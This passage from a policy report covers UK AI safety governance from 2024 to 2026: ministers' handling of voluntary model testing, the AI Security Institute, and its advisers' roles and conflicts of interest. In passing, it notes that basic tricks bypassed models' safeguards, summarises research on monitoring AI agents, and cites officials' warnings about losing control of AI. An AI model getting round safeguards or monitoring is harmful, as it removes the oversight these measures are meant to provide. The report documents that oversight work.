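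That exchange seems to be the closest a minister came to announcing that the government had shelved Labour's 2024 plan. Kendall could point to a success for her case-by-case approach. After Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images, she had backed the regulator Ofcom to use its existing powers, which include fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's relevant worldwide revenue. xAI had then changed its product. But Ofcom could act because the images were illegal and had already appeared. The approach is less suited to a danger that a tester finds before anyone is harmed.

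Her tone became more urgent six weeks later, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. In an open letter to business leaders on 15 April, she wrote that the Institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". Serious attacks had until then depended on a few highly skilled criminals, she wrote, but AI could increasingly do their work. She added that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, she asked company boards to discuss cyber risk regularly rather than leave it to their IT staff, and to rehearse their response to an attack. She announced no new duty for AI developers.

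In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at the defence think tank RUSI on 28 April, Kendall (2026) extended the same trend, saying that by the end of 2027 AI would complete in hours what took software engineers weeks. She called for Britain to have "greater control", meaning national influence over a technology that a few foreign companies dominate. She did not discuss people losing control of AI systems. Her Sovereign AI programme was to invest £500 million in British companies, about twice what the Institute was then due to receive over four years.

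In the same speech Kendall said she was "extremely proud" of the Institute and promised that it and its foreign counterparts would publish best practice on evaluating models. She rejected calls to pause AI as "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, arguing that other countries would carry on regardless. This is a serious objection to Britain stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to an international pause or a law on testing.

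### Kanishka Narayan

Clark left the government in the September 2025 reshuffle. Transformer judged that she had made little impression on AI policy. Her successor, Narayan, was a former technology investor who already knew the arguments about catastrophic risk. He had told a conference in late 2024 that ministers should consider long-term and immediate harms together, "not in an 'either or'" way. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks, said he had discussed loss of control over AI with Narayan, whom he described as "concerned, open-minded".

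In office he defended the existing system. In a written answer published on Parallel Parliament in March 2026, he said the Institute existed to deepen understanding of frontier AI risks and make their evaluation more rigorous. He added that it worked to ensure that AI delivered "on its potential for UK growth". The Institute's original mission, to minimise surprise, did not include that aim.

MPs pressed Narayan harder on 20 May, in exchanges that Westminster Brief reproduced. One asked whether voluntary commitments were enough when leading scientists were warning of existential risk. Narayan listed regulations that apply once people use an AI system. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, said the Institute's work before release had not prevented Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that the law already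 covered many of those images and that conversations about further policy were continuing. When a Liberal Democrat asked where the AI bill was, Narayan responded by talking about the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

Narayan also told MPs that the Institute was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models. "Engaged with" is vaguer than "tested". The Institute could also lose that access for reasons outside the companies' control. Later in 2026, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from receiving some frontier models. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in October that the Institute had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law would not necessarily have preserved the Institute's access, since American companies would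 still have had to obey their own government.

Pressure for legislation had grown by September. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the government answered that this was not the right approach. Narayan told the Commons that month that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024. He wrote that public safety could be at significant risk if capabilities outpaced the means of controlling them. He also said that existing security measures would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents with AI agents. On 23 September, more than two years after the manifesto promised a law, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business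 and science committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### Autumn 2026

Ministers began to describe risk in terms that Sunak had used only alongside reassurances. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the world was entering "the age of super intelligence" and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". According to Carrillo (2026), in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*, he told developers "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" and announced amendments to a cyber security bill to cover loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents. De Zoete and Burnikell warned Burnham in a letter on 29 November that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development.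 They believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was under way. The next day Burnham told MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. He proposed an international agreement on human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse, to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He insisted that it was not "all doom", but The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reported that he admitted the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

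## What did the advisers do?

Henry de Zoete was Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street in 2023, and in November 2026 he co-signed the letter warning Burnham about AI. Colleagues or official sources credit him and three other advisers, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Matt Clifford and Jade Leung, with helping to create the Institute.

In British government, a special adviser is a political appointee who serves a particular minister, can give party political advice and normally loses the job when the minister leaves. A policy adviser employed as a civil servant must be impartial and can stay on under a new government. Ministers can also appoint an outsider directly to a specific task, and that person may be unpaid and keep other jobs.

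None of the four seems to have been a special adviser while working on AI. De Zoete had been one under the education secretary Michael Gove from 2010 to 2013, but he advised Sunak as a civil servant, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). Rajkumar was a civil servant too. Clifford was a "ministerial direct appointee", according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). The government did not specify Leung's employment status when she became the prime minister's adviser, but she kept her job at the Institute, then part of DSIT.

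| Adviser | Advisory post | Status | Advised or reported to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Senior policy adviser, until August 2024 | Civil servant | Technology secretary |
| Henry de Zoete | AI adviser in Downing Street, 2023 to 2024 | Civil servant | Prime minister and deputy prime minister |
| Matt Clifford | Representative to the AI Safety Summit, August to November 2023 | Direct appointee | Prime minister |
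| | AI opportunities adviser, January to July 2025 | Direct appointee, unpaid | Prime minister and technology secretary |
| Jade Leung | AI adviser, August 2025 to September 2026 | Not specified | Prime minister and technology secretary |

### Nitarshan Rajkumar

Rajkumar worked as a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco and then as an AI researcher at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. He joined the British government around mid-2022, before DSIT existed. That year he also helped Ian Hogarth and another investor, Nathan Benaich, with their annual review of the field, "particularly on AI Safety", as they wrote in State of AI's *2022 report launch* (2022). Hogarth therefore knew his work before becoming chair of the Taskforce.

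The most specific evidence of Rajkumar's importance comes from Hogarth, in the Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed "just one AI researcher", Rajkumar, who was the technology secretary's AI policy adviser. Less than a year later the Institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Because Rajkumar was initially the only AI researcher in the department whom ministers could consult, he probably had a lot of influence, but Hogarth's account does not show what he advised.

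*Nitarshan Rajkumar*, a profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where he is a visiting fellow, credits him with co-founding the Institute and co-creating the Bletchley summit and Britain's supercomputing programme. Such profiles usually rest on the person's own account. He made much the same claim in his farewell post in August 2024, quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*. Clifford responded that few people deserved more credit for Britain's progress in "state capacity in AI", meaning the government's own ability to understand and deal with the technology. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar "did an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen". Both men had worked with him and were well placed to know, but people also tend to be generous when a colleague leaves.

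There is little independent evidence of what he did. UKTN called him a leading figure behind the summit without describing what he did there. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker introduced him as a co-founder of the Institute, but may have been repeating his biography. None of these accounts connects him with a particular decision, such as making access voluntary or choosing the first test areas.

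"Co-founder" is also not a formal title, and several people could claim it. De Zoete's official biography credits him with leading the strategy that produced the Institute, and the Cabinet Office has said that Leung played "a leading role in establishing" it. These claims are compatible because Rajkumar worked in the department while de Zoete was in Downing Street. Rajkumar was probably one of several people who built the Institute, and the one with the most technical knowledge at the start.

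The supercomputing programme, the AI Research Resource, gives British researchers access to public machines large enough for AI work. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* named the first two as Isambard-AI and Dawn, which together would increase Britain's AI supercomputing capacity at least thirtyfold. The programme also helped the Institute, because DSIT later guaranteed it time on public supercomputers.

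Rajkumar's published views on AI risk are mostly in academic papers with many co-authors, so it is hard to tell which arguments are his. In January 2024, while still a civil servant, he co-wrote *Visibility into AI Agents*, about systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. The paper argues that regulators and others need to know where, why, how and by whom these agents are used. It assesses three ways of finding out: giving agents identifiers, monitoring them in real time, and keeping logs of their activity. It accepts that these measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

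They focused on agents already in use because the severity of the effects "may not be apparent during development". This is also a problem for the Institute, whose best-known work is testing models before release. A government that accepted the argument would want a way to monitor models after release.

Mila's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* page lists two more papers he co-wrote. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that an investigator could find out whom to contact to shut down a faulty one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* comes closest to a statement of his views on state capacity. It argues that the obstacles to governing AI are partly technical, and that technical work can help governments see where to intervene, judge whether a measure would work, and enforce it. That fits with what he did in government, but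 the argument is general and doesn't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is or whether he thought Britain should make testing compulsory.

In autumn 2024 the European Commission appointed Rajkumar as a vice-chair of one of the groups drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group, according to the November 2024 draft by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues. Rajkumar was one of nine experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter, which applies to models that could pose large-scale risks. The EU published the final code in July 2025 (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025).

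In a statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs described the code as a "voluntary tool" for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies can refuse to sign the code, but they still have to obey the Act. The body Rajkumar had helped to set up in Britain could only ask companies to cooperate.

### De Zoete and Clifford in Downing Street

Before working on AI policy, De Zoete was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Brexit, and later co-founded a company that moved households to cheaper energy deals. According to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, he led Britain's AI strategy under Sunak, including the creation of the Institute and the Bletchley summit, and was the country's co-lead negotiator for the Seoul summit in 2024. This is an official biography, so it has the same weakness as Rajkumar's profile.

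De Zoete returned in March 2026 as DSIT's part-time adviser on AI and investment, and said he hoped to help "make Britain the place for tech and AI". DSIT told Trendall's publication that it had followed civil service recruitment rules, but did not say, when asked, whether it had advertised the job or considered anyone else. In August he became director of the Institute, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported, and Adam Beaumont went back to GCHQ. Within six months, de Zoete had moved from courting technology investors to running the body that tests AI companies' models. His clearest public statement about the risks appears to be the letter to Burnham, which he signed as the Institute's director.

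Clifford, a venture capitalist, dealt more with companies and foreign governments. A profile in TIME credits him with helping to design the Taskforce in spring 2023, modelled on the team that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. He then led the negotiations at the Bletchley Park summit. The day after it ended, he joined the Institute's advisory board, and he became its vice-chair.

His main concern, as he explained it to TIME, was that the state no longer knew how a dangerous technology was developing. Governments had developed nuclear weapons themselves, so officials knew how the work was going, but private companies were building the most advanced AI. Governments had protocols for communicating with each other, he said, but until 2023 "they didn't have that for OpenAI and Anthropic". This is a good argument for the Institute even if one doesn't expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

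Under Labour, Clifford's work was mostly about growth. He led the AI Opportunities Action Plan in the summer of 2024, and Starmer appointed him AI opportunities adviser in January 2025. In a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025), Feryal Clark described the job as bringing together a team from Downing Street and DSIT to "seize AI opportunities". He left for personal reasons at the end of July, less than seven months into a one-year term.

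### Was the circle too small?

In 2023 critics faulted Sunak for neglecting present harms and for who was advising him. On 14 September, Politico published an article by Laurie Clarke headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". A doomer, in this argument, is someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. By late October critics were attacking the summit for "a narrow cast list and a doom-laden focus", Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government. Gill thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead internationally.

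The circle of people involved was small. DSIT had one AI researcher, who already knew the Taskforce's chair, and Clifford was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. He also declared that a relative who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit, had been seconded to DSIT.

But Sunak's concern about extreme risks may not have come from the advisers. He had heard about these risks from the companies' chief executives in May, and hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the statement on extinction. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit in June.

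The Institute's early work was also more practical than the word "doomer" suggests. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser as well as Bengio. Its first published tests, in April 2024, covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models acting on their own. The Institute found that even basic tricks could bypass publicly available models' safeguards, which is worth knowing even if AI never threatens humanity's survival. The critics' complaint that Sunak consulted too few people was stronger than their complaint about the risks he chose.

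Labour faced a similar complaint in 2025, but this time critics were worried about the influence of investors rather than of people who feared an AI catastrophe. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, told the newsletter Democracy for Sale that the government should consult a wider range of experts. Someone in the industry complained to the newsletter that Starmer had let one investor write the policy and then accepted all 50 of the investor's recommendations at once.

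### Clifford's business interests

Clifford co-founded and co-owns Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* revealed in January 2025 that Clifford had been on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund focused on AI, while writing the action plan. DSIT had left this out of his public register. Clifford replied that the role was unpaid and that he had attended no meetings and had not advised on any AI company. DSIT said he had declared all his relevant interests to the department.

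The newsletter later got the full list through a freedom of information request. According to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, Entrepreneur First had stakes in 449 technology companies, and Clifford had dozens more in his own name. George Havenhand of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption said that withholding so many interests raised "serious questions" about how well DSIT was managing the conflicts.

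DSIT did place restrictions on Clifford, which it published in its 2025 update to the register. He could not make new AI investments while he was adviser and had to stay out of decisions on public contracts. He also had to try to sell his shares in Faculty, an AI company, for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement, and he had done so by late February. Officials could use the full list to enforce these terms, but outsiders could not check that they had. DSIT withheld the list, apparently because it was commercially sensitive. That might justify hiding the size of a stake, but it is a weaker reason for hiding the company's name.

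This dispute mattered more for Labour's growth policy than for the Institute. Clifford's published holdings include none of the big developers whose models the Institute tests, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

His next job was closer to the Institute's work. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would be its managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds science with public money. Two days later, in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah told Narayan that holding both posts was a "clear conflict of interest".

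The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied that officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July and had agreed safeguards with him in August, including that he would stay out of any ARIA decision that might benefit Anthropic. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign from ARIA but stayed until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), he said he did not want his new job to become a distraction, but The Guardian reported that MPs had forced him out. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026) complained that British start-ups would now compete with "the UK's best-connected AI lobbyist", who was supposed to be their champion.

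McDonald's letter was only about ARIA. In July 2025, ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025) still listed Clifford as vice-chair of the Institute's advisory board. It is unclear whether he left the board before he joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Institute tests.

### Leung's two jobs

Leung was governance lead at OpenAI until 2023, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). She joined the Institute's team in October 2023 and had become its chief technology officer by May 2024. When Starmer chose her to replace Clifford in August 2025, she kept the technology post and split her time between the Institute and Downing Street, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025).

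She told the New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments" kept her up at night. Her two jobs partly addressed that worry, because if the Institute found something alarming in a new model, she could explain it to the prime minister the same day, without a chain of officials summarising it first.

But the arrangement had drawbacks. If Starmer had to ask whether the Institute needed more money, better tests or different leaders, his AI adviser would have been judging her own organisation, and he had few other people to ask. The director was also in an awkward position because one of his senior staff reported to the two politicians at the top of the hierarchy. If he disagreed with her, he could not be sure that they would hear his side.

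Leung's advisory job also included promoting AI. When she stepped down, Narayan praised her for securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages the building of data centres. An adviser who wants companies to invest in Britain has a reason to stay on good terms with them. So does the Institute, because it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. Combining the jobs therefore strengthened an existing incentive. A separate adviser might have been freer to recommend a law the companies disliked.

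There is no public evidence that Leung slanted her advice or a test result. But the government announced no arrangement for her to step aside when Starmer considered the Institute's budget or leadership, although another official could have handled those matters in her place. The conditions it had published for Clifford were mostly about investments. DSIT did not expect his roles as vice-chair at the Institute and chair of ARIA to conflict with advising the prime minister, but it asked him to tell the permanent secretary if he thought a conflict might arise.

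Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* pointed out that the Institute had lost Leung's full attention. The Institute also lost its founding director, Oliver Ilott, when he moved to the DSIT post that oversaw it. Ilott has led Burnham's AI Taskforce since August 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She took a smaller role on each side, as vice-chair of the Institute and security adviser to Ilott's taskforce. In late October Burnham was still looking for an adviser to cover frontier AI, its use in public services and its effect on jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). An adviser from outside the Institute could assess it more independently, but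 would probably still depend on its staff for much of what the government knows about unreleased models.
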